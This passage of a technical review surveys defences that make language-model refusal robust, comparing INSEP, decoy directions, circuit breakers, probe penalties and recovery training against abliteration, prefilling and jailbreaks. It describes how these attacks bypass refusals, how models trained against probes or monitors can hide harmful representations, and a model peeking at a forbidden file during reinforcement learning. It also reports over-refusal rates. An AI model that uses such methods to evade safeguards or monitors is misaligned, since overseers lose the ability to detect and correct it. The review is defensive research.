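The strongest evidence for independence is that only 1% of harmful requests succeeded after Coalson and Hong deleted all ten directions from the trained Llama 3. They also trained another version by deleting only the latest direction in each round, so the model could keep relying on the earlier ones. Deleting all ten of that version's directions raised the success rate to 97%. Both versions had several directions that could trigger refusal when added, so finding several such directions doesn't show that refusal is redundant.

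Some mechanism outside the ten directions must have kept the fail-closed model refusing. But when Coalson and Hong searched the finished model for a new direction and deleted only that one, 17% of harmful requests succeeded. Deleting this single direction did more damage than deleting the ten from training, so the surviving mechanism probably still depends partly on a signal that an attacker can find.

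In the jailbreak measurements, the failures look less independent. Harmful requests activated the first five directions, and jailbreaks weakened all five together, by between 10% and 58%. PAIR and AutoDAN weakened the first two directions by more than half and the next three by 25% to 45%, while GCG weakened all five by only 10% to 15%. Coalson and Hong take the remaining activity as confirmation that some mechanism always survives, but the measurements are averages over many prompts, so they don't show how often all five directions become too weak on the same prompt. The last five directions were hardly active on any prompts, which leaves fewer working mechanisms than the ten rounds might suggest.

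Prefilling gives the clearest example of a shared cause. It succeeded between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time on the fail-closed Llama 3, which kept refusing after ten directions were deleted. All the model's refusal mechanisms may act mainly at the start of the answer, which prefilling skips. But on both Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B, prefilling succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, although the training included no prefilled answers.

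The evidence therefore supports the claim that refusal is redundant when the directions found in training are deleted, but it doesn't support the 0.8% case for attacks in general. To estimate how close a model comes to that case, researchers would have to record which mechanisms fail on each prompt and how often they all fail together.

### Making the refusal direction harder to estimate

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a loss on the hidden states to protect open models against abliteration, a permanent edit to the weights that deletes the refusal direction. Attackers usually estimate that direction from the difference between the average harmful and harmless states, so INSEP makes the two kinds of states overlap along it.

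If each state's score is its position along the estimated direction, the separability is

d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

where m is a group's average score and v its variance. Suppose the averages are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1. Then d = 16/2 = 8. Moving the averages to 4.2 and 3.8 lowers d to 0.08. Multiplying every state by ten changes nothing, because the top and bottom of the fraction both grow a hundredfold. INSEP therefore avoids the scaling problem of the prototype loss for image classifiers.

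At each step, INSEP trains on the prompts in the batch that are easiest to separate. Additional losses on the output preserve the original model's refusals and harmless answers, and teach the model being trained to refuse after a prefilled opening.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They attacked the models with four kinds of abliteration and with prefilling, and retrained every defence three times. Harm is scored from 0 to 1. They calculated the composite score by multiplying one minus the harm score by the share of MMLU accuracy the model retained, and then by the lowest of its coherence, its directness and the share of harmless requests it didn't refuse.

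| Defence | Main idea | Average harm | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Overlap harmful and harmless states | 0.083 | 0.799 |
| Circuit breakers | Redirect harmful states | 0.308 | 0.563 |
| ART | Refuse after deletion | 0.352 | 0.556 |
| Latent adversarial training | Refuse under disturbance | 0.225 | 0.517 |
| Booster | Resist harmful fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.474 |
| No defence | – | 0.499 | 0.469 |
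| ReFAT | Refuse after deletion | 0.586 | 0.391 |
| AMRA | Disguise the refusal signal | 0.162 | 0.378 |

(AMRA's figures cover only seven of the models.)

The composite score matters because a broken model can still get a low harm score. After latent adversarial training, the smallest Llama model had a harm score of only 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests.

ReFAT, which deletes a single direction during training, produced models that were more harmful under attack than undefended ones. Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harm from prefilling (0.003) but hardly reduced it under the standard form of abliteration (0.436, compared with 0.455 without a defence). It did better against other forms of abliteration.

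INSEP's designers also designed this benchmark, and they ran the other defences at their published settings, which may not suit every model. When they tuned five of the seven defences on Qwen2.5 7B, the best competitor reached 0.763, below INSEP's untuned 0.865. Most of the competitors had no training against prefilling, but INSEP stayed first on average when the researchers excluded that attack.

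It is unclear whether INSEP spread refusal or only hid it. On the smallest Llama model, the estimated direction ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, which is about chance. A different direction still did so 99.9% of the time after training. Deleting that direction didn't remove refusal either (the harm score was 0.036), so the model was refusing through some mechanism that neither direction captured. Brugere and colleagues did not locate it, and it could be a single mechanism that standard estimates miss.

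The protection also depended on which token the attacker targeted. INSEP trains on the last token of the prompt. When attackers could choose among the last five tokens, the worst harm score rose to 0.328. Extending the training to all five lowered it to 0.133.

None of the seven defences helped much against harmful fine-tuning. After 100 training steps on the smallest Llama model, the undefended version's harm score was 0.727 and INSEP's was 0.717. Four of the defended models scored worse than the undefended one.

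### Decoy directions

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) more explicitly hides refusal. It leaves the refusal mechanism where it is and edits a few little-used units so that harmful prompts also produce a large, irrelevant signal. An attacker who compares average hidden states then mostly finds and deletes this decoy instead of the refusal signal. Each run takes about two minutes on one GPU and doesn't retrain the model.

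On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate of the standard deletion attack from 85% to 1.8%. The rate rose to as much as 65% when attackers knew about the defence and adapted to it. The best of the trained defences that Muhamed and colleagues used for comparison did only slightly better, at 58%. A decoy leaves refusal as concentrated as before, so a low success rate for the standard attack is weak evidence that a model has spread refusal more widely. An adaptive attack is a better test, but Coalson and Hong's defence has passed only a partial version, in which they deleted fresh directions from the finished models one at a time.

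## Can a network satisfy an internal safety loss without becoming safer?

A decoy direction makes one measure of refusal misleading. An internal safety loss is also a measurement of the hidden states, and training lowers it by whatever change to the weights is easiest. The loss could therefore fall while the model stays as easy to attack as before, in at least two ways. Every layer could depend on one crude signal, or the hidden states could move to a place where the loss no longer detects the harm. The case for the first possibility rests on how the residual stream works, not on experiments. The second has some experimental support, mainly from one small model.

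### One flag, thirty-two losses

Suppose developers attach a linear probe to each of a model's 32 layers and train the model so that every probe labels requests correctly. Layer 1 learns to detect alarming words. When it finds them, it adds a flag of 5u to the residual stream, where u is a unit vector, and the later layers leave this component alone. Each probe reads the hidden state h along u with a bias of −2.5, so its logit, the raw score that it converts into a probability, is

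logit = h·u − 2.5

For a harmful request with the flag, the logit is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 at every layer. Each probe gives "harmful" a probability of 92%, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−2.5)), or about 0.08. A harmless request has no flag, so its logit is −2.5 and its loss is the same. All 32 losses are therefore close to zero on the training data.

If an attacker rewrites the request without alarming words, the flag disappears. Every logit falls to −2.5, and every loss on the harmful request rises to log(1 + e^2.5), or about 2.58. The losses rise together because the same feature had satisfied all 32. A vote across layers wouldn't help, because all 32 layers would switch from classifying the request as harmful to classifying it as harmless.

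Training also puts little pressure on the model to develop a second signal. Once the flag is in place, the gradient on each logit is about 0.08, compared with 0.5 when a probe assigns both classes equal probability. Making the flag larger can remove most of the remaining gradient. With a flag of 10 and a bias of −5, each loss falls to about 0.007, but the model still has only one signal.

### What would break the argument?

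The example assumes that the flag persists to the final layer. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) supports this, noting that most features in the residual stream change relatively little from layer to layer. But Azizi and colleagues found that directions can change in models that apply the same block of weights repeatedly. After one pass, a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, while the refusal direction was still changing. Even in the model where it was closest to its final direction, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.842.

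If the flag's direction changed between layers, probes that all read the same u would fail, but the layers still wouldn't be independent. Each probe trains at its own layer, so if layer 10 turns the flag from u to another direction w, the probes above can learn to read w. Removing the flag at layer 1 would still make all of them fail. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, found that most of the change at each layer of seven small models resembled a transformation applied to each token separately. Such a transformation can re-encode a flag but can't bring in new evidence from other tokens. The rest of each update could bring in new evidence, though, and it had a disproportionate effect on the output.

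The argument also fails if later layers compute their own evidence that a request is harmful. For example, layer 12 might detect harmful intent and add 4u to the request's representation whenever the first flag is missing. Probes from layer 12 onward would then output a logit of 1.5 and still label the request correctly. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes a backup of this kind, in which deleting some refusal features in early layers activated previously inactive features in later layers that also contributed to refusal.

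Finally, the example applies the losses to the running sum. If it instead applied them to each layer's output before the addition, as representation noising does, every later layer would have to read the flag and write its own copy.

### When hidden states move but behaviour doesn't

A label loss rewards the model for making harm easy to read from its hidden states. Other losses penalise hidden states that look harmful, and a model can lower these in a different way without becoming safer. Suppose a frozen probe reads only the first of two dimensions, and harmful text produces the state (5, 0). If training moves that state to (0, 5), the frozen probe reads zero, but a new probe can find the same information in the second dimension. If the later layers also learn to read the second dimension, the model writes the same answer as before.

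Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested a penalty of this kind on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model without safety training. They fine-tuned it on toxic online comments and added a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_text + λ × p_probe(h)

Here p_probe(h) is the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe predicts from the average hidden state at layer 20. The aim was for the model to learn from the comments without becoming more toxic.

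They also tried preference training. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and they used the probe only to pick the best and worst. Training then made the best answer more likely relative to the worst, with no gradient passing through the probe. The table gives the share of toxic answers and the AUC of two kinds of probe. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic answer above a random non-toxic one.

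| Training | Toxic answers | Original probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe as penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes as penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Preference training, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Preference training, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |

The penalty made the original probes slightly less accurate, but new probes could still detect toxicity about as well as before. In a single training run, the toxicity rate fell by only three percentage points (three answers out of 100). Raising λ as high as 1,000 did not consistently improve the results.

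Wehner and Fritz suggest that the penalty mostly lowered all the probe scores without changing their order. If a toxic answer scores 3 and a harmless one scores −1, subtracting 4 from both gives −1 and −5. The probe's estimate of the probability that the toxic answer is toxic drops from 95% to 27%, so the penalty falls sharply, but the two scores are still 4 points apart.

Preference training reduced toxicity much further from the original model's 23%, and the original probes stayed accurate. They may have stayed accurate because the probe's score could only affect which text the model learned to write, so training had no direct way to change the hidden states so that the probe missed toxic content. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether the model stopped representing toxic content or still represented it but wrote something else.

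Two 2026 papers report more success. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used an internal score to penalise a model for peeking at a forbidden file during reinforcement learning. Every version of the penalty reduced peeking to at most 0.4% of attempts. The model solved the task honestly 48% to 60% of the time when the score came from its own hidden states, and 71% when a frozen copy of the original model scored the text. The trained model can't directly change the frozen copy's hidden states, so it can lower that score only by changing what it writes.

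*Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to reduce the reasoning that a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. The share of such reasoning fell, and the frozen probe still ranked the remaining cases perfectly. If training had only hidden the behaviour from the probe, the probe should have become less accurate.

Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that models trained against an internal monitor sometimes learned to evade it, depending on the monitor's design.

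A loss that holds hidden states in place has a similar weakness. Defences such as Vaccine are based on the assumption that a model stays safe if harmful fine-tuning can't move its hidden states far from those of the safe model. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its hidden states could move, and harmful abilities still returned. Distance may be the wrong measure, because a small movement along the refusal direction can affect safety more than a large one in another direction.

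### Adding a constraint on the output

The circuit-breaker loss trains a network to turn hidden states for harmful text away from their original direction. This loss could also fall without removing the information that makes the harmful answer possible. Suppose the original state has length 5 and training adds a component of length 50 at a right angle to it. The cosine similarity between the new and original states is then 5/√(5² + 50²), or about 0.1, although the new state still contains the whole original state. Transformer layers usually rescale a state before processing it, so the original content would reach later layers at about a tenth of its normal strength, but they might still be able to use it.

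Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, name this risk explicitly. They warn that a model could shift or disguise its harmful representations without making the harmful answers much less likely. Their version of circuit breakers therefore adds a constraint on the probability of the text itself. In the simpler defence from which they take the idea, the constraint has the form

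L_floor = max(0, τ − L_text)²

where L_text is the next-token loss on a harmful answer and τ is the lowest loss that avoids a penalty. The default τ is 5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.7% per token. Llama 3 8B normally has a loss of about 1.56 on very harmful answers, or 21% per token, so its penalty would start at (5 − 1.56)², about 11.8. The model can't remove this penalty by moving its hidden states unless the answer also becomes less likely.

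If L_text is an average over the answer, the network might also satisfy the constraint by raising the loss on only the first few tokens. In a 20-token answer, a loss of 36 on each of the first two tokens and 1.56 on each of the rest averages 5. The penalty would be zero, but an attacker who prefilled those two tokens could get the rest of the answer as easily as before.

The honeypots in the title are answers that sound harmful but are useless. One example tells a would-be malware author to tap the Ctrl keys three times. Training makes both honeypots and real harmful answers less likely, but it favors honeypots over real harmful answers, so an attack that gets through is more likely to produce a useless answer.

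The next table shows how often attacks obtained usable harmful instructions, according to a judge that Simko and colleagues told to ignore honeypots. "Output constraint" is the simpler defence, with no loss on hidden states. The embedding attack optimises vectors added to the request. In the adaptive attack, a second language model learns through reinforcement learning to rewrite requests for the model it is attacking. Prefix tuning places two vectors, trained on a large set of harmful answers, before every request.

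| Model and attack | No defence | Output constraint | Circuit breakers | Circuit breakers with honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, embedding | 36.0% | 20.8% | 12.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, adaptive | 66.3% | 58.1% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, prefix tuning | 68.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, embedding | 57.0% | 32.5% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, adaptive | 60.0% | 59.5% | 44.4% | 8.3% |
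| Qwen3 8B, prefix tuning | 63.0% | 41.3% | 61.0% | 32.0% |

The honeypot version was better in every test on Qwen3. On Llama 3 it was better only against the embedding attack, which Simko and colleagues had also used to choose its settings. They say this led them to choose a strong preference for honeypots, which seems to have been a poor setting against the adaptive attack.

These results don't show whether the constraint stopped the model from satisfying the circuit-breaker loss without becoming safer. Simko and colleagues did not compare circuit breakers with and without the constraint with all else equal, and their default settings for circuit breakers give direct training on harmful answers a weight of zero. The output constraint alone did almost nothing against the adaptive attack on Qwen3, so the large improvement there probably came mostly from the honeypots. Six outside AI safety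 researchers rated the remaining answers 0.84 out of 4 for practical guidance, compared with 1.95 for ordinary circuit breakers.

### Sharp boundaries that don't transfer

A label loss could also teach the model details of the training data that have little to do with harm. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared two ways of detecting harmful prompts from the hidden states of nine models with 1.2 billion to 70 billion parameters. One used a linear boundary optimised to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The other used only the average hidden state of each class.

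The optimised boundaries had a higher AUC than directions between the class averages (0.954 versus 0.911) when the test prompts came from the same seven benchmarks as the training prompts. Both methods scored 0.889 when Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh.

Another measure is separation, the gap between the two classes divided by the spread within them. For the optimised boundaries, separation fell from 2.80 on the training data to 0.85 on the three hardest benchmarks, so they kept only 31% of it. The two methods based on class averages kept 92% and 95%, falling from about 1.05 to about 0.95. Class averages were therefore much more stable but only slightly better on the new data.

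An example with two features shows how this can happen. One feature measures harmful content, with a gap of 1 between the classes and a spread of 1. The other measures writing style, with a gap of 0.2 and a spread of 0.05. An optimised boundary gives a feature more weight when its spread is small, so it weights style 80 times as heavily as content, whereas the direction between the class averages weights content five times as heavily as style.

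| Method | Separation on training data | Separation when style no longer differs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised boundary | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| Direction between class averages | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Sim and Park left the models' weights unchanged, but an internal label loss trains the hidden states as well as the boundary, so it could strengthen a previously weak style feature. This makes it risky to judge the trained model with the same classifier and benchmark used for its loss. Developers could base the loss on class averages instead, but nobody has shown that their greater stability would persist after training.

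### Tests that separate a harm representation from a shortcut

The table lists six tests on which the two explanations predict different results.

| Test | Result that favours a harm representation | Result that favours a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh probes | Behaviour improves, and old and new probes agree | The old probe's score improves, but a new probe finds the same information and behaviour hardly changes |
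| Unseen harm categories | Protection extends to harms that the loss never covered | Protection stops at requests that resemble the training data |
| Harmless look-alikes | The model answers them and still refuses harmful requests in bland wording | The model refuses them and misses the bland harmful requests |
| Causal intervention | Changing the supervised features changes refusal | The probe's score changes, but refusal doesn't |
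| Loss of one signal | Other layers still detect harm, and the model refuses | All the layers fail together, and the model complies |
| Adaptive evaluation | Attacks that silence every layer are hard to find or ruin the answer | One small change silences every layer and leaves a useful harmful answer |

Fresh probes are most useful for losses that hide or move harmful states. They are less informative about a label loss, because a new probe should easily find the label under either explanation. Researchers should also compare the scores as well as the AUC, which doesn't change if every score falls by the same amount.

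Tests on unseen categories should use data from a different source. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but a probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, which suggests that those datasets hardly tested for an understanding of harm.

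Wang and colleagues also built harmless look-alikes by replacing the harmful part of each request, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On AdvBench, the Llama probe correctly classified 99.5% of the harmful originals but only 20.6% of the harmless copies, labelling the rest harmful. Its accuracy rose to 96.0% when the researchers rephrased the copies, so it had apparently learned the form of the requests. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words. These results concern probes on unmodified models, so they don't show that the models lack a better representation of harm.

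A related check is to filter out text that gives the behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that this lowered the AUC of probes for sycophancy, bias and deliberate underperformance by 8 to 38 points.

A causal intervention can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Gemma 2 9B. They took a probe for true and false statements and broke the hidden state down into thousands of simpler features. They ranked these features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

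Deleting features that were high in both rankings changed the model's answer for up to 27% of statements. Deleting the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and deleting random features changed it for 1%. Yet the probe-only deletions changed the probe's score much more than the shared ones did. Most of what a probe measures may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour, at least in this task.

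*SafeDepth* (2026) describes a request for a fake news report that a probe at layer 16 clearly identified as harmful. The model refused when layer 21 ran, but in similar cases skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

A representation can pass the causal test without representing harm well. The flag in the 32-probe example could directly trigger refusal, so deleting it would change the model's behaviour even though the flag responds only to alarming words. Judging the representation also requires the results for unseen categories and look-alikes.

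To test what happens when a network loses one signal, researchers should remove the signal where it first appears and then check every later layer. If all 32 logits fall from 2.5 to −2.5, the layers shared one source. If the logits recover from layer 12 upwards, they should find out whether a backup has formed or the removal missed part of the original signal. They should repeat the test with disguised requests, which may defeat several crude signals at once.

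An adaptive evaluation should target all the supervised layers at once, as the failed image defences showed, and count an attack as successful only if it elicits a useful harmful answer. The evidence for a harm representation is stronger if several different attacks with large budgets fail on the model but succeed on a comparison model in which researchers have planted a shared flag.

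## Can training on outputs alone make safety as deep?

A loss on the output scores a model's behaviour directly, while a loss on hidden states scores a proxy for it. The output loss also sends gradients back through every layer, so developers don't have to choose which layers to supervise, and a model can't lower the loss by moving information to where a probe won't detect it. On this view, ordinary safety training is shallow because of its examples and the way it scores outputs, and developers should fix those before supervising hidden layers.

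The DeepRefusal tests give some support to the view that training on outputs alone can make safety as deep as supervising intermediate representations does. In those tests, training on harmful answers that turn into refusals stopped nearly all prefilling attacks, even without deleting hidden signals.

### What ordinary safety training changes

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Using 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, they measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token of the answer. KL divergence measures how far apart the predictions are, and is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so a few tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model predicts much as the base model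 does.

Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the base model how to continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed just by making the opening likely.

Standard methods do little to correct this. People who write example answers don't naturally start giving bomb instructions and then refuse to finish. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

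The concentration on early tokens also helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

### Training on recovery

Their remedy keeps the loss at the output and changes the examples. Each one contains a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training then makes the refusal more likely:

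loss = −log π(r | x, h_≤k)

Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues used only 256 such examples, and mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers to preserve its abilities. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2 7B before and after this training. The sampling attack tries different settings for how randomly the model picks its tokens.

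| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training also raised the divergence from the base model at later tokens, so it increased token depth. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But GCG still succeeded almost a fifth of the time, and some of the improvement against it may come from the additional ordinary refusals.

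Qi and colleagues also designed an output loss for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It multiplies the usual gradient at token t by a weight

w_t = 2σ(β_t × (log π_old − log π_new))

where σ is the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to the training token. The weight starts at 1. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as it was. With β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight falls to about 0.02 and the model almost stops moving. With β = 0.1, which they used for later tokens, it is still 0.89.

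Fine-tuning on harmful examples then raised Llama 2's attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the usual loss. The model still learned to summarise conversations nearly as well (a score of 50.1 against 51.7). But this protects a model only while the company runs the training, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use the usual loss.

### Longer harmful openings

The tests of recovery training used prefilled openings of up to 40 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* used much longer ones. It fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests in more than 3,500 tokens on average, and used the beginnings of these answers as prefills.

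After a 500-token harmful opening, a Gemma 2 9B model with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The same model without that training refused at most 1.3% of the time. Recovery training therefore extended well beyond short openings, but it still failed in about half of these cases. The problem wasn't limited to small open models either: Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. (These figures count an answer as a refusal only if a stock phrase appears in the next 50 tokens, so they would miss a model that quietly changed the subject.)

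The paper describes an arms race in which deeper training only moves the failure point later. A defender of output training could reply that the harmful openings in Qi and colleagues' recipe were at most 100 tokens long, and that longer ones might well push the failure point past any answer of practical length.

Two other results are harder to answer in this way. AutoDAN, which rewrites the prompt, succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% against the original, so recovery training gave no protection against that attack. Just 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions also cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%.

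The safety signal that returns when the researchers insert the assistant's opening tokens held up much better. A linear probe on those tokens detected at least 99.7% of the 500-token cases on Gemma, and still detected more than 99% of the 100-token cases after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning. This is good evidence for monitoring hidden states as a model runs, but it doesn't show that a training loss on those states would last longer than recovery training did. The probe also wasn't strictly necessary, because inserting the same tokens and letting the model write a short continuation brought refusals back to between 79% and 94%.

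### Why later tokens may get no training signal

Young (2026) argues in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that shallow safety is the optimal result of standard objectives. In Young's setting, training lowers the expected harm of the model's own answers and penalises distance from the base model. Each whole answer gets a single harm score from 0 to 1.

Let h_t be the harm score to expect after the first t tokens if the model writes the rest itself. Token t contributes the change in that expectation, and the contributions add up to the answer's final score:

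Δ_t = h_t − h_(t−1)

Harm = h_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request half the time, so the expectation h_0 is 0.5. If the response starts with "Sure", the model always complies and the expectation rises to 1, and if it starts with "Sorry", the model always refuses and the expectation falls to 0. The first token therefore contributes plus or minus 0.5, and later tokens contribute 0.

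Young then proves that the gradient of expected harm at position t is a covariance:

gradient at t = average of Cov(h_t, ∇ log π(y_t | y_<t))

The second term is the change to the weights that would make the chosen token more likely. The covariance is positive for changes that favour harm-raising tokens, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. But at the tenth token of an answer that began with "Sure", h_t is 1 whatever the model writes next. A constant has zero covariance with everything, so training does not favour any token over another at that position. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position that can still affect the outcome, and positions beyond it contribute no gradient.

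The proof holds only if harm is completely certain by then, but real models sometimes abandon a harmful answer partway through. Suppose the model in the example abandons 2% of its "Sure" answers at the tenth token, and a judge counts those answers as safe. The average squared contribution at that token is then about 0.01, compared with 0.24 at the first token. Training could in principle use this weak signal, but the signal shrinks as training succeeds because the model gives fewer "Sure" answers from which to recover. Young's claim that standard objectives can't produce deep safety, however well developers optimise them, is therefore too strong for models that sometimes recover, although it may be nearly true in practice.

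Young's remedy also uses an output objective. It supplies harmful openings and penalises the model at every position for giving a low probability to tokens that begin a refusal. The penalty at position t has weight μγ^(t−1), where γ is at most 1. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimal model raises the log-odds of producing such a token by exactly μγ^(t−1).

Suppose the base model would turn back with a probability of 0.1% at any given token, and μ is 7. With γ = 1, the probability rises to 52% at every position. With γ = 0.99, it is 37% at token 10, 1.3% at token 100 and back to 0.1% at token 500. An objective that fades with depth therefore produces the pattern in *Any-Depth Alignment*, where safety lasts for more tokens but eventually fails. Keeping γ at 1 avoids this but moves the model away from its base distribution at every position, which may damage its other abilities. These calculations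 describe ideal distributions, and a real network may be unable to learn to recover from every possible opening.

### Tokens and layers

None of this implies anything about layers. Young's theory does not cover circuit breakers and similar methods, and Young only conjectures that hidden states might have a horizon of their own.

Circuit breakers and recovery examples both supply harmful answers that the model wouldn't have written, so both give a training signal beyond the harm horizon. Circuit breakers apply that signal to hidden states, and recovery examples apply it to the output. The proof is a good argument for training on later tokens, but it doesn't show where in the network the loss should be applied.

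### Spread over layers without robustness

Output training can also change how refusal spreads across the layers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with three output objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Reasoning-augmented SFT uses example answers that first explain whether the request is safe. ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, trains on pairs of answers and raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

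The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 disguised harmful requests, and on StrongREJECT with seven prompt styles. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
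| Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

To see where each model represented refusal, Nguyen and colleagues measured the distance between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts at each layer, relative to the average length of that layer's hidden states. In Llama and Qwen models trained with SFT or ORPO, this refusal strength peaked between layers 22 and 30 and declined in later layers. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak.

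A model can spread refusal over more layers and still be less robust. The models trained with reasoning spread refusal more widely than ORPO did, but ORPO had about half their attack success rate on WildJailbreak, on both Llama and Qwen. ORPO's over-refusal was also lower on Llama, so it wasn't refusing everything there.

The result is weaker evidence about why ORPO did better, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and the researchers therefore trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods shared a set of 20,000. Llama also scored lower on general ability after ORPO, answering 28.5% of a small set of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 35.5% after SFT.

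The measure of spread is also weak, because a single signal that persists in the residual stream would appear at every layer. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped in hidden states from harmless prompts one layer at a time, swaps in late layers affected refusal most under all three objectives. Training with reasoning may have spread the visible signal across layers more than it spread the decision to refuse. A model with independent refusal mechanisms at many layers could still be more robust.

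### Varying how refusals begin

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests that refusal depends so heavily on one direction partly because nearly all refusals start with the same word. If so, changing the training text could alter refusal's internal structure with very little effort.

The loss on the first token of a refusal has a simple gradient at the last hidden state:

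g = Wp − w_r

Here w_r is the output head's vector for the target token r, and Wp is the average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with "I", every example contributes the same −w_r, and training pushes all the hidden states in much the same direction. Using different first words changes w_r between examples, so training pushes the hidden states in more varied directions.

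Stable rank measures this spread. It is 1 when all the rows of a matrix point the same way and grows as the rows spread more evenly across more directions. For the matrix of target tokens, it equals one divided by the share of the most common token. With 40 refusals, it is 1 if they all start the same way, 8 if eight openings appear five times each, and 13.3 if 16 openings are distributed as evenly as possible.

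Labunets tested this on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The training data paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. To make the models comparable, Labunets stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, then deleted the refusal direction estimated at layer 8. More varied first tokens raised the stable rank of the refusal-related hidden states, mostly in middle and late layers, and made the deletion less effective. The deletion lowered the refusal rate during training by at most 55 percentage points with eight first tokens and 37.5 points with 16.

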